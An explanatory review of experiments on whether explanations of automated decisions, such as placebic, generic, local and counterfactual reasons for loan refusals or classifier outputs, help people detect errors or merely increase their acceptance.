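# How explanations can make people accept wrong or unjustified automated decisions

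## What is an explanation of an automated decision supposed to do?

An automated decision is a decision about a person made by a computer system, or by a human relying on the system's output. Banks use such systems to approve or refuse loans, employers to choose whom to interview, and schools to flag students who may have cheated. Many of these systems use machine learning, in which software derives a decision rule from records of past cases. This rule is often too complex for anyone to read, so organisations often attach an explanation to the decision. Laws in the United States and the European Union also require some of them to disclose something about how they decided. Researchers have run many experiments on how these explanations affect readers. The central question is whether an explanation helps readers judge a decision better or only makes them more likely to accept it.

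### One refusal, four explanations

Suppose a bank's system has refused a woman's loan application. The bank has recorded her income as £30,000 a year. The bank could send her any of four explanations.

A lender could write: "We refused your application because it did not meet our criteria for approval." This is a placebic explanation, a sentence in the form of a reason that tells the applicant nothing she could not have worked out from the refusal. Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, wrote several such sentences for a nutrition app, including one that asked for personal details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau prohibits a very similar kind of explanation. Under its rule *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender may not simply cite its internal standards or the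 applicant's failure to reach a qualifying score.

A generic explanation gives a reason that would fit many cases and reveals little about the one at hand. The sample refusal letters in the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* contain a checklist of such reasons, including "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested". An applicant given this reason learns that her income counted against her, but not what figure the lender used or how far short she fell. The same rules allow a lender to write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short, because lenders need not describe how or why a factor counted.

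With a local explanation, the bank would list the features of her case that raised or lowered the system's output. For example, her income might have taken 20 points off her score and her short time in her current job another 5, while her clean repayment record added 8. One widely used method, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), estimates such effects by changing the input and observing how the output changes. The applicant would then know which facts affected her score most, but not what would have been enough for approval.

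A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to differ for the outcome to change. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of an applicant who was refused a loan but would have received it with an income of £45,000. In general, the system returned score *p* because certain variables had the values *v*₁, *v*₂ and so on, and it would have returned *p*′ if those variables had had other values and everything else had stayed the same. Ideally, the change is as small as possible. The applicant learns one change that would have been enough, but not why the bank sets its threshold where it does. Other changes, such as a longer employment record or a smaller loan, might have worked equally well.

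### Winning acceptance and exposing errors

Suppose the refusal was a mistake because a clerk entered the applicant's income as £30,000, while her payslips show £50,000. If the counterfactual explanation includes her recorded income, she can spot the error at once. The local explanation may lead her to it if the bank prints the recorded values next to their effects. The generic explanation is a weaker clue, because many people earn too little for the loan they want and she may well conclude that she is one of them. The placebic explanation gives her nothing to check.

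Her income could really be £30,000 and the refusal could still be a mistake, because the system underrates people in her position and she would have repaid the loan. All four explanations could then be accurate, and she could read them all without finding the fault. The counterfactual explanation might even make the refusal look sounder than it is, because she now knows that she falls below a precise standard.

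The same explanation can thus persuade someone to accept a decision and fail to expose an error in it. Weller (2017), in *Challenges for Transparency*, treated these as separate goals. One of his eight purposes of transparency is to let a person understand a particular decision, check that the system worked properly and challenge the decision if it did not. Another is to make a person comfortable enough with a decision to keep using the system. Weller also distinguished the audience of an explanation from its beneficiary. An applicant who uses an explanation to check a refusal is both, but if its purpose is to make her comfortable, she is still the audience while the deployer, the organisation that runs the system, benefits.

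He warned that a deployer might use an empty explanation as "a psychological tool to soothe users". He illustrated the danger with a 1978 experiment in which people let a stranger go ahead of them at a copying machine about as readily for an empty reason as for a real one.

Weller was also concerned about explanations with real content. An explanation can be faithful, meaning that it closely matches what produced the output, and still be chosen from many faithful ones because it serves the explainer. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) describes a rejected job applicant, Kenji, who would have got the job if he had had one more year of experience or if he had been white. An employer that mentions only the missing year tells the truth but withholds the fact Kenji most needs.

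The example also shows why recourse differs from contestation. Recourse means changing one's circumstances to get a better decision in future, so it depends on facts that a person can change, such as experience. Contestation means challenging a decision as wrong to have it reversed, and it often depends on facts that the person cannot change and that the decider had no right to use. Wachter and colleagues hoped that counterfactual explanations would help people to understand decisions, contest them and alter future ones. Huang and Grote doubt that any one counterfactual can serve both recourse and contestation. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, note that advice on recourse assumes that the decision is valid, whereas a person who contests it starts from the possibility that it is not. They add that deciders have little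 incentive to supply evidence against themselves.

Acceptance can still be an honest aim. An applicant who understands why she was correctly refused may avoid a hopeless appeal, and Wachter and colleagues regard trust as essential for society to accept automated decisions. An explanation can also do some good even if nobody reads it closely. According to the legislative history in Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, the drafters of a 1976 amendment to US credit law expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to give reasons. But an explanation that makes people more willing to accept decisions in general also makes them more willing to accept wrong ones.

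### Decision subjects and overseers

The applicant is the decision subject, the person the decision is about. Many experiments instead study the overseer, who sees the system's output and can follow, adjust or reject it. In a bank, the overseer might be a loan officer.

The applicant and the officer have different information. The applicant knows what she earns, so she can catch a typing error in her income that the officer would miss without asking for payslips. The officer sees hundreds of files and may notice that the system keeps marking down the self-employed, which no one could tell from a single letter. Their powers differ even more. An officer with the authority can overturn the refusal immediately, whereas the applicant can only complain, appeal or apply again.

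Research on oversight has tried to specify what the officer's role requires. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adopts four requirements from earlier work: the power to change what happens, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control and fitting intentions. Overseers are typically experts in the relevant field or people trained to spot AI failures. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats the job as a signal detection task, in which the overseer looks for cues that something has gone wrong. A badly designed screen can hide a cue, and a tired or unmotivated overseer can overlook it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) adds that overseers may rely on the outputs so heavily that they miss erroneous or unfair ones. The applicant, by contrast, has only one decision to think about and good reason to hope that it is mistaken.

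A result about one group therefore may not hold for the other. A local explanation that doesn't help loan officers catch errors might still show an applicant that the bank has her income wrong. A polite reason that placates an applicant may have no effect on an officer who reads it fifty times a day.

Explanations are harder to provide for decision subjects when a human overseer makes the final decision, because the applicant needs to know both what the system recommended and how the overseer judged that recommendation. Huang and Grote limit their account to fully automated decisions for this reason. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how people rely on AI advice and found that 20 used laypeople or online crowd workers. Much of the evidence about overseers therefore comes from people who don't do this work professionally.

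### What the experiments measure

Rated trust is the trust people report on a questionnaire. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), a study of explanations from large language models (LLMs), participants rated their agreement with statements such as "I trust the AI system's outputs" on a seven-point scale. Eiband and colleagues used a five-point scale. These ratings measure an attitude, and Raees and Papangelis caution that people may trust a system highly just because it tends to agree with them.

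Perceived fairness is also a rating of how fair people find a decision or the procedure behind it. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) links it to explanations through "informational fairness", roughly the sense of having received adequate reasons. According to the review *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), one study found that fairness ratings fell when explanations helped people see that a system distributed benefits unevenly, and rose when they helped people see an equal distribution.

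Acceptance means going along with the decision. For an overseer, it is the share of outputs she follows. For a decision subject, it is her willingness to let the decision stand, which researchers can gauge by asking whether she agrees with it or would appeal.

The remaining two measures require the researcher to know which outputs were wrong. Overreliance is the share of wrong outputs that people follow, and error detection is the share that they reject or correct. When the only choices are to approve or refuse, the two rates add up to 100 percent.

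Measures of overreliance can count an overseer as overreliant even if she would have made the same mistake without the system's advice. Most of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed therefore ask participants to decide before they see the advice and then let them revise their decision, so that researchers can see whose mind the advice changed.

Freiesleben and colleagues define "wrong" in a way that fits the loan case. Let *y* be 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if she would not. The normatively correct decision equals *y*, which means lending only to those who would repay. Since nobody can observe *y* in advance, the bank lends when the probability of repayment, given the applicant's features *x*, exceeds a threshold *τ*. A decision that follows the true probability *p*(*x*) is epistemically correct, even if the applicant later defaults through bad luck. The actual decision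 uses the model's estimate of that probability and the features on file. The file may contain a typing error, and the model may underestimate the probability for people like her. A decision can also be unjustified without being wrong in this sense. For example, a bank that refuses someone because of her race has wronged her even if she would have defaulted.

### Why right and wrong decisions need separate counts

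Raees and Papangelis note that the rate at which people agree with an AI system does not show whether they were right to agree. A little arithmetic makes the point. If a share *a* of the outputs is right, then

acceptance = *a* × (share of right outputs followed) + (1 − *a*) × (share of wrong outputs followed).

The same total can come from very different parts. An imaginary loan officer reviews 100 recommendations, 80 right and 20 wrong, first without explanations and then with one of two kinds of explanation.

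| Condition | Right outputs followed | Wrong outputs followed | Acceptance | Error detection | Correct final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 70% | 50% | 70% |
| Explanation A | 80 of 80 | 5 of 20 | 85% | 75% | 95% |
| Explanation B | 70 of 80 | 15 of 20 | 85% | 25% | 75% |

Both explanations raise acceptance by 15 points, but the officer catches more errors than before with A and half as many with B. Overall accuracy also rises in both cases, so neither acceptance nor accuracy reveals the problem with B. When a system is usually right, people who follow it more often will usually score better, whether or not they have learned to recognise its mistakes.

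Real experiments show a similar pattern. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge used-car prices with advice from an AI system that was right three times out of four. Explanations made participants' decisions more accurate and also made participants more willing to follow the advice, whether or not it was correct. Participants had mostly become more compliant, but a report of the accuracy gain alone would have suggested that explanations help people judge advice.

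In an experiment with 320 people, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues found that written explanations made people rely more on the AI whether it was right or wrong, with no meaningful change in accuracy (*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, 2026). *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) formally separates how often a person follows the system from how well they tell one case from another.

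The same reasoning applies to decision subjects, though the counting is harder. If complaints fall after a bank starts to explain its refusals, the explanations may have satisfied people whom the bank rightly refused, or they may have stopped people with good grounds for appeal from complaining. The bank can rarely tell which from its records, because refused applicants never get the chance to repay a loan. Experimenters avoid the problem by using cases with known answers. Marusich and colleagues, for instance, asked participants whether particular students had passed a course, and could check the responses against the students' actual grades.

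## Do empty reasons work as well as real ones?

The idea that an empty reason persuades people as well as a real one comes from a psychology experiment that did not involve computers. Researchers have since repeated it in various forms with apps, image classifiers and hospital software, with conflicting results. The original experiment also supports a narrower claim than the one it is famous for.

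### The copying machine

Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, observed 120 adults at a copier in a university library in New York. Just as someone was about to put money in the machine, an experimenter asked to go first. Some people heard only the request, "May I use the xerox machine?" Others also heard a placebic, or empty, reason, "because I have to make copies", which anyone could have guessed from seeing the experimenter at a copier with papers. A third group heard the request with a real reason, "because I'm in a rush". The experimenter had either 5 or 20 pages to copy. The favour counted as small if the other person had more pages than the experimenter, and as large if they had fewer.

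Langer and colleagues reasoned that people who listened to what was said would respond to the placebic reason as they did to no reason, because it added no information. People who habitually granted favours whenever they heard a reason would treat the placebic reason like the real one. The researchers expected people to follow this habit for small favours and to listen to the content for larger ones.

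| Favour | No reason | Placebic reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60% (9 of 15) | 93% (14 of 15) | 94% (15 of 16) |
| Large | 24% (6 of 25) | 24% (6 of 25) | 42% (10 of 24) |

For a small favour, the empty reason raised compliance by 33 percentage points and the real reason raised it by 34. For a large favour, the empty reason had no effect, while the real reason raised compliance by 18 points, although that difference fell short of statistical significance.

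Later writers often left out the second row. The blog post *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024) quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who wrote that "almost any statement that had the general form of an explanation was accepted". But three out of four people refused a large favour when they heard the placebic reason. This matters for automated decisions because a refused loan is far more serious for the applicant than a short wait at a copier. If the experiment applies to loan applicants at all, it suggests that they would not be persuaded by a letter that gives an empty reason.

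The results are also statistically uncertain. According to the blog post's calculations, the 33-point gap for small favours has a standard error of 14 points, which puts it just over two standard errors from zero. Across both kinds of favour, compliance was 37.5% with no reason, 50% with the placebic one and 62.5% with the real one. The 12.5-point gap between the first two has a standard error of 11 points. Even the contrast between small and large favours is uncertain, at 33 points with a standard error of 19. One of the two experimenters also knew what the researchers hoped to find.

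Langer and colleagues ran two further experiments by post. In one, they sent 40 secretaries a memo that asked only to be returned to Room 238, which did not exist. Nine of the ten secretaries who received it in the form most common in their office, an unsigned request, returned it, compared with 60% of the 30 who received other forms. In the other, 55% of physicians returned a pointless questionnaire if its cover letter followed a familiar pattern and 32% if it did not. Among people picked from the telephone directory, 20% returned it with the familiar pattern and 37% without. These experiments varied the form of a request and gave no reasons, so they provide little evidence about empty explanations. Secretaries might also have thought it prudent to comply with an odd memo.

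*Mindlessness or mindfulness* (Folkes, 1985) again tested requests made at copying machines. In the first of four studies, with 82 people, fewer complied when the experimenter said "because I don't want to wait" than "because I feel really sick". In two more studies, with 42 and 96 people, reasons that cited something the asker could control, such as not wanting to wait, also got less compliance than the requests Langer and colleagues had used. Folkes could not reproduce the original result and concluded that people do think about what they hear.

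Langer and colleagues replied that nothing in these results changed their position: "People are sometimes mindful and sometimes not." They had a point, since "I don't want to wait" is a poor reason but not an empty one. Folkes showed that a bad reason can do worse than a better one, so it isn't true that any reason will do. Her finding doesn't settle whether an empty reason works better than no reason when little is at stake. But Langer and colleagues also conceded that the effect occurs only sometimes, and such an effect cannot support the general lesson that many people drew from the experiment.

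### Empty reasons from software

In 2019, Eiband and colleagues adapted the copier experiment to a nutrition app. They chose a low-risk product to match the small favour requested in the original, and divided 30 people with a background in IT into three groups of ten. Each participant planned meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose four to six kilograms in three months. She disliked salad and wanted to avoid it if this did not affect the result too much. At lunch the app recommended a salad and offered two alternatives. The researchers had scripted every recommendation instead of using an algorithm.

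One group saw no explanations. A second group saw placebic ones, such as "Please enter your age, weight and height because the algorithm takes them into account." At mealtimes, this group read that the recommended dish would bring the best result "since it was calculated by the algorithm". A third group read real explanations, which mentioned calories, nutritional values and how certain the system was.

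Nobody in the group without explanations chose the salad, while four people did in each of the other two groups. Two of the ten people without explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine in the placebic group and all ten in the real group. Eight people in the placebic group felt that they had understood how the app processed the data, although the text they read contained no information about this, compared with six in the real group.

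With groups this small, the experiment can suggest an effect but not establish one. Eiband and colleagues ran no significance tests. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples, shows that chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as zero against four about 9% of the time. The tie between the placebic and real groups is even weaker evidence, because four out of ten in both groups is compatible with a true difference of 40 percentage points in either direction.

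The placebic text about the meal was also not quite empty. It promised the best result, and the four people who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother, so they may have responded to that promise rather than to the word "since". Four people in the group given the real explanation chose the salad too, but they pointed to the system's high certainty. The salad was not clearly a mistake, because the mother cared about both her weight and her taste, so the experiment measures acceptance and cannot show overreliance.

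In *Explaining Recommendations in E-Learning*, Ooge, Kato and Verbert made a similar comparison on a working system. They recruited 37 pupils aged 13 to 18 to use Wiski, a website that recommends maths exercises. Twelve pupils read a real explanation that the exercise matched their level, with an estimate of how many attempts they would need and the number their peers had needed. Another twelve read that the exercise "is recommended because this is what Wiski's algorithm calculated". The remaining 13 saw a recommendation without a reason.

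The placebic reason did not raise trust on any of the researchers' measures. Pupils who read it gave Wiski the lowest median ratings of the three groups for competence and integrity, but the differences from the group without reasons could easily be due to chance. Pupils who read the real explanation scored higher than both other groups on a combined measure, which averaged their beliefs about the site, their intention to return and how transparent they found it. They did not score higher than both groups when the researchers directly asked whether they trusted the recommendations.

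Some pupils noticed that the explanation was empty. One wanted to know why it was better to solve this particular exercise. But another pupil took the explanation at face value, writing that the algorithm had recommended the exercise and "thus I trust the algorithm".

Pupils who saw a placebic reason accepted more recommendations than those who saw none (p = .039), as did those who saw a real one (p = .007). An empty reason may therefore change behaviour without changing reported trust, which a questionnaire alone would miss. However, the evidence for this is thin. Ooge and colleagues compared acceptance with a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in only one direction. A two-sided test, which they had used to compare trust ratings between the placebic and no-reason groups, would have given a p-value of about .08 for the placebic reason. Accepting an exercise also carried little risk,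 much like letting someone make five copies.

In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) studied professional users in a higher-stakes setting. They asked 16 hospital staff, 12 of them ward managers or their assistants, to review suggested changes to a shift plan. Each person saw one set of six suggestions with explanations and one set without. The explanations were short phrases such as "reduction of overstaffing". They were generic rather than placebic, because each truthfully named the planning problem that the change would reduce most.

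Participants liked the explanations. Of their 49 coded remarks about them, 32 were positive and four were negative. But they accepted about as many suggestions with explanations as without (an average of 4.50 and 4.44), and they were no more confident in their decisions. Eye tracking showed that, with explanations, the median share of viewing time spent on the shift plan fell from 71% to 64%, while the share spent on the suggestions and their explanations rose from 19% to 24%.

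Rollwagen and colleagues infer that the explanations replaced independent checking and reassured people, as placebic explanations would. They may be right, but their experiment had no group that received placebic explanations, and reading any extra text could have taken time away from the plan. They also didn't score the quality of the suggestions, only how many people accepted, so their data can't show whether paying less attention to the plan led to worse decisions. Sixteen people are too few to rule out a modest effect on acceptance, but the result does show that professionals can appreciate explanations without following the advice more often.

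The effect of an empty reason may also depend on whether readers think a person or a machine is giving it. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) reviews several earlier experiments on this. In one, placebic explanations increased trust and reduced uncertainty only when people believed a human had written them. In another, on the removal of online posts, they made human moderators seem less biased but had no such effect for AI moderators. But a third experiment found that placebic explanations strongly increased agreement with an AI classifier. The copier result involved one person asking another for a favour, and these studies give mixed evidence on whether empty reasons also work when they come from software.

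### Senseless reasons

In three other experiments, people received explanations that had content but made no sense or had no connection to how the system worked. These explanations lowered trust in two of the experiments.

Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, showed 60 students 40 pictures of cats and dogs, each with a label from a simulated classifier. The classifier was right 95% of the time for half of the students and 70% of the time for the other half. Some students saw no explanation, while others saw red boxes over the parts of the picture that had supposedly determined the label. The boxes covered either informative features, such as ears and snouts, or uninformative areas, such as background trees and patches of fur. The students then predicted whether the classifier would label each of 50 new pictures correctly.

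Students who had seen the meaningless boxes expected significantly more mistakes than either of the other groups, even though the classifier had performed equally well for all of them. They also gave lower estimates of its accuracy when asked directly, but this difference was significant only in comparison with the group that saw no explanations. The meaningful boxes did not make the classifier seem more accurate than having no boxes did.

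Nourani and colleagues say the meaningless boxes made students underestimate the classifier, but the students may have been using good judgement. They had to predict its performance on pictures they had not seen before, and a classifier that recognises a dog by the trees behind it could well fail on a dog indoors. A box around a tree is not placebic like the reasons in the copier experiment, because it appears to reveal something important about the system.

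Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, used a larger sample, with 286 valid responses from 327 recruits. Participants judged whether 15 tweets were offensive, first on their own and then again while seeing a classifier's predictions. They were split into nine groups, which differed in how often the classifier was right (97%, 76% or 3% of the time) and in whether its predictions came with no explanation, four highlighted words that had driven the prediction, or four words picked at random.

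The researchers checked that the two kinds of highlighting really differed. Given only the four decisive words, the most accurate classifier produced the same classification as on the full tweet 98% of the time, compared with 74% for four random words and 50% expected from guessing.

They measured trust with a questionnaire and by how often participants switched from a correct judgement to the classifier's wrong one. The second measure appears below as a share of the times participants could have made that switch.

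| Classifier's accuracy | Highlighting | Mean reported trust | Correct judgements abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | None | 3.0 | 6% |
| 97% | Random words | 2.7 | 17% |
| 97% | Decisive words | 2.7 | 36% |
| 76% | None | 2.6 | 11% |
| 76% | Random words | 2.2 | 13% |
| 76% | Decisive words | 2.6 | 12% |
| 3% | None | 2.0 | 9% |
| 3% | Random words | 2.0 | 7% |
| 3% | Decisive words | 1.9 | 7% |

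Random highlighting reduced reported trust in the classifier that was 76% accurate, whereas faithful highlighting left it unchanged. Random highlighting may also have made people more alert. Participants who had at first made the same mistake as this classifier corrected themselves in 19% of cases with random highlighting, 9% with faithful highlighting and 5% with none. Neither kind of highlighting increased trust in the classifier that was nearly always wrong.

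The results for the best classifier are harder to explain. Both kinds of highlighting lowered reported trust, yet people shown the faithful kind followed the classifier's wrong answers six times as often as people shown no highlighting. On this measure, empty explanations misled fewer people than real ones. However, each participant had only about one chance to make this mistake, because the classifier was right 97% of the time and each participant saw only 15 tweets. Papenmeier and colleagues call the measure ambiguous and highly variable.

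Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023), in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, tested "bogus" explanations, which sounded sensible but had nothing to do with how the prediction was made. Eighty people listened to clips of ten old Eurovision Song Contest entries, read the lyrics and guessed whether each song had come first or last. They then saw the predictions of a supposed AI system, which the researchers had set to be right half the time. For 40 people, each prediction came with a paragraph written by ChatGPT. The researchers had picked a line of the lyrics at random and told ChatGPT to explain the prediction as though it were based on that line.

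Seven people who read these paragraphs changed at least one answer to match the system, compared with ten who saw only the predictions. Six people with explanations and nine without gave up a correct answer. Reported trust was higher with explanations, with a median of −0.22 against −0.55 on a scale from −2 to 2, but only 31 people filled in that questionnaire. None of these differences was statistically significant. By chance, the group with explanations had also done better before seeing any predictions, with 70% of its guesses correct against 63%, so its members had less reason to change their minds.

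Most of the 23 people who commented on the paragraphs' plausibility found them plausible; two called them implausible and three were unsure. Some paragraphs praised a singer's delivery or a song's tempo. Participants knew that the system had worked only from the artist's name, the country and the lyrics, but none pointed out the discrepancy.

### Does plausibility make the difference?

These results might be consistent if people accept empty reasons that look plausible but lose trust when the reasons are visibly senseless. The evidence is better for the loss of trust. Nourani and colleagues found a clear loss of confidence with meaningless boxes, and Papenmeier and colleagues found one with random words for the 76% classifier. But senselessness cannot fully explain the loss, because faithful highlighting reduced reported trust in the best classifier as much as random highlighting did. The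 words that matter most to a classifier may also look strange to people.

The first half of the idea is more doubtful. Plausible or unobjectionable text made people more likely to grant small favours at the copier and seemed to raise trust in the nutrition app. It did not raise trust among the pupils who used Wiski, or persuade more people in the Eurovision experiment. Spillner's participants found the paragraphs reasonable but still kept their own guesses, perhaps because they had committed to an answer before they saw any advice.

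None of these experiments compared a plausible empty reason with a senseless one in the same format. The empty reasons people accepted were sentences, and the ones that reduced trust were highlighted words or parts of pictures. The two kinds also differ in whether a reader can check them. "This is what Wiski's algorithm calculated" makes no claim about the exercise that could be false. But when a box marks a tree as the reason for identifying a dog, anyone can see that the reason is poor. Whether readers can check the reasons, rather than how plausible they sound, could explain the different results.

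A bank that picked a reason at random might tell an applicant that it refused her loan because her employment record was too short. If she had held the same job for 20 years, she would know at once that the reason was wrong. A letter with a placebic, or empty, reason would not carry that risk for the bank.

### Why experiments need a placebic group

Most experiments cannot separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of receiving any explanation at all. Mohseni and colleagues (2018), in *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI*, found that most of the studies they reviewed compared people who saw an explanation with people who saw none. These groups differ both in what they know and in whether they were given a reason, so if the first group trusts the system more, either difference could be the cause.

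A placebic group separates the two. The effect of a real explanation, compared with none, is the sum of two steps:

real − none = (placebic − none) + (real − placebic)

Comparing an empty reason with no reason measures the effect of giving any reason at all, and comparing a real reason with an empty one measures what its content adds. For small favours at the copier, the presence of a reason accounted for 33 of the 34 points and its content for 1. For large favours, content accounted for all 18 points. An experimenter who had compared only the real reason with no reason would have credited its content in both cases, and would have been wrong about the small favours.

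*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) reports an experiment that shows the same problem with explanations of AI. Participants judged how large a model's error was, using the case's features, a numerical local explanation and some performance figures. Some also read a written explanation of the case, while others read one that belonged to a different case. The matching text made people more confident than no text did (p = .002), but the mismatched text produced most of that increase. Average confidence was 3.95 with the matching text, 3.90 with the mismatched text and 3.81 with no text. Accuracy was 48%, 46% and 45% respectively, and these differences were no larger than chance would produce.

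A badly chosen control can also mislead. If Nourani and colleagues had compared only meaningful boxes with meaningless ones, they would have found that students expected better performance after the meaningful boxes, and might have concluded that good explanations build confidence. The group without boxes showed that the meaningful boxes had not raised expectations and the meaningless ones had lowered them. An experiment therefore needs all three groups. The placebic text should match the real explanation in length, format and tone and, unlike the nutrition app's placebic text, should make no promises of its own.

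An empty control is harder to create for pictures, because every highlight points at something. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) used a map of whatever stood out visually in an image, whether or not the model had relied on it. The paper calls this control critical and notes that earlier work lacked it. Eye-catching areas are often important, so such a map looks reasonable, unlike a box around a tree.

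Eiband and colleagues also recommended placebic text as a baseline, and suggested that an app could display it as a placeholder until it had collected enough data for a real explanation. Ooge and colleagues agreed about the baseline but advised against the placeholder, because low ratings from pupils in their study suggested that it might make a site seem less honest.

Even with the right groups, the result depends on what the researchers measure. *Beyond Satisfaction* compared placebic explanations with "actionable" ones, which people could use to improve their understanding of a task. Participants found both equally satisfying, but those given actionable explanations did significantly better on objective tests of understanding, a difference that a satisfaction survey alone would not have shown.

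## Do explanations help the person in charge notice a wrong output?

An overseer could use a system's explanations to catch its mistakes. If a hiring system marks an applicant down for poor English, a recruiter who sees that reason can open the applicant's CV and find that she is fluent. Researchers have tested this idea with job applications, used cars, skin lesions and parole decisions. Explanations have sometimes made people more accurate overall, but there is little evidence that they help people recognise when the system is wrong.

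### Job applicants scored too low

In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (2026), Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues asked 218 people to judge how well six applicants suited a job as an insurance and finance clerk. Participants saw each applicant's CV and a suitability score between 0% and 100%, supposedly from an algorithm, then gave their own score. Six graduate students in industrial and organisational psychology had rated the applicants beforehand, and the researchers treated these ratings as the correct answers.

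The system scored three applicants correctly and the other three 40 percentage points too low, giving 20%, 30% and 20% to applicants who deserved 60%, 70% and 60%. Hunsicker and colleagues chose 40 points after a pilot study of how large an error had to be for people to notice it.

Half of the participants also saw a local explanation of each score, a bar chart showing how far the applicant's work experience, education, final grade, Microsoft Office skills and English had pushed the score up or down, on a scale from −2 to +2. When the score was too low, each bar was also one or two points too low. One chart showed an applicant's final grade as a strong negative and their English as a negative, although the CV on the same page listed an above-average grade and fluent English. The researchers built in these contradictions so that anyone who compared the chart with the CV would realise the score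 was wrong.

They measured how closely people followed the system by the distance between the two scores:

deviation = |system's score − participant's score|

A small deviation from the system's answer is good when the system is right and bad when it is wrong. If an applicant deserves 60% and the system gives 20%, a participant who answers 55% deviates by 35 percentage points and almost corrects the error, while one who answers 30% deviates by 10 points and leaves most of it in place. Unlike an accept-or-reject choice, this measure captures partial corrections.

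Participants moved away from the wrong scores by 27 points on average, compared with 15 points for the correct scores. If nearly all of the movement away from the wrong scores was upwards, they undid about two-thirds of the error. But participants who saw the charts stayed significantly closer to the wrong scores than those who did not. This effect was small, as whether someone saw the charts accounted for about 3% of the variation in how far people moved from the wrong scores (a correlation of −.17). The charts made no significant difference for the correct scores.

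The charts also made people feel that they understood the system better. On a five-point scale, their average rating of statements such as "I understand how the algorithm works" was 3.04 with charts and 2.58 without. This feeling did not help them correct the scores.

Hunsicker and colleagues had expected the charts to work through expectation violation, a mismatch between the outcome a person expected and the one they received. They predicted that a wrong score would surprise people, that a chart would make the surprise stronger, and that surprise would make people trust the score less and correct it more. After each applicant, participants rated how far they agreed with the statement "The algorithm returned a value that I expected."

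Most of this prediction held. Wrong scores surprised people more than correct ones (3.36 against 2.74 on a five-point scale), and people who were more surprised made larger corrections. Participants moved 12.3 points further from wrong scores than from correct ones. Surprise statistically accounted for 5.3 of those points and for the whole difference in reported trust. However, the charts did not make wrong scores any more surprising, which was how they were supposed to help. The role of surprise is also less certain than these figures suggest. Participants reported it after giving their own score, so some may have said they were surprised because they had just disagreed with the system.

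Hunsicker and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why the charts made people correct less. Offering an explanation may have made the system seem trustworthy, or people who felt they understood the score may have seen less need to check it. The content of the charts may also have persuaded people, since a participant who only glanced at one would have seen several apparent reasons for a low score. The experiment had no placebic group, so it could not separate these possibilities.

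The finding also needs replication because it came from an exploratory analysis. The researchers had predicted that explanations would expose errors, and they tested for the opposite effect after seeing the pattern in the data, though they had noted beforehand that explanations might convince people instead of informing them. They report p < .001 for the key interaction, between seeing a chart and the accuracy of the score, but their test statistic (F = 7.40) corresponds to a p-value of about .007, which is still fairly strong evidence but weaker than they reported.

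### More correct decisions, fewer errors caught

In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, people made more correct decisions with a richer display even though they caught fewer of the system's mistakes. Each participant looked at 16 listings with photographs and technical specifications and decided whether the asking price was reasonable or too high. GPT-5.1, a language model, gave the advice, and three car experts had determined the correct answers.

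The simplest version of the display showed only the system's overall advice. Other versions added a written explanation, or two separate verdicts from the model, one based only on the photographs and one only on the specifications. The most detailed version had all of these, with an explanation for each verdict.

| What participants saw | Right advice followed | Wrong advice overridden | Correct decisions |
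|---|---|---|---|
| Overall advice only | 68% | 44% | 62% |
| Advice and separate verdicts | 72% | 36% | 63% |
| Advice and explanation | 72% | 40% | 64% |
| Advice, separate verdicts and explanations | 77% | 35% | 67% |

A participant could be correct only by following right advice or overriding wrong advice. Since three-quarters of the advice was right,

correct decisions = 0.75 × (share of right advice followed) + 0.25 × (share of wrong advice overridden).

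With the unrounded figures, the plainest and richest versions give:

- plainest: 0.75 × 67.8% + 0.25 × 43.8% = 50.85% + 10.95% = 61.8%
- richest: 0.75 × 77.4% + 0.25 × 35.4% = 58.05% + 8.85% = 66.9%

For every 100 listings, people with the richest version followed correct advice about seven more times and caught two fewer errors. They made five more correct decisions overall because correct advice was three times as common as wrong advice.

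The same change in behaviour would lower accuracy if the system were right less than about 47% of the time. Suppose that a share *a* of the advice is right and that people react to the richest display as they did here. They would follow 9.6 percentage points more of the right advice and override 8.4 points less of the wrong advice, so their accuracy would change by 9.6*a* − 8.4(1 − *a*) points. If the system were right 40% of the time, accuracy would fall by about one point.

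Participants could have scored 75% by following every piece of advice, more than they scored with any version of the display, but they would have caught no errors.

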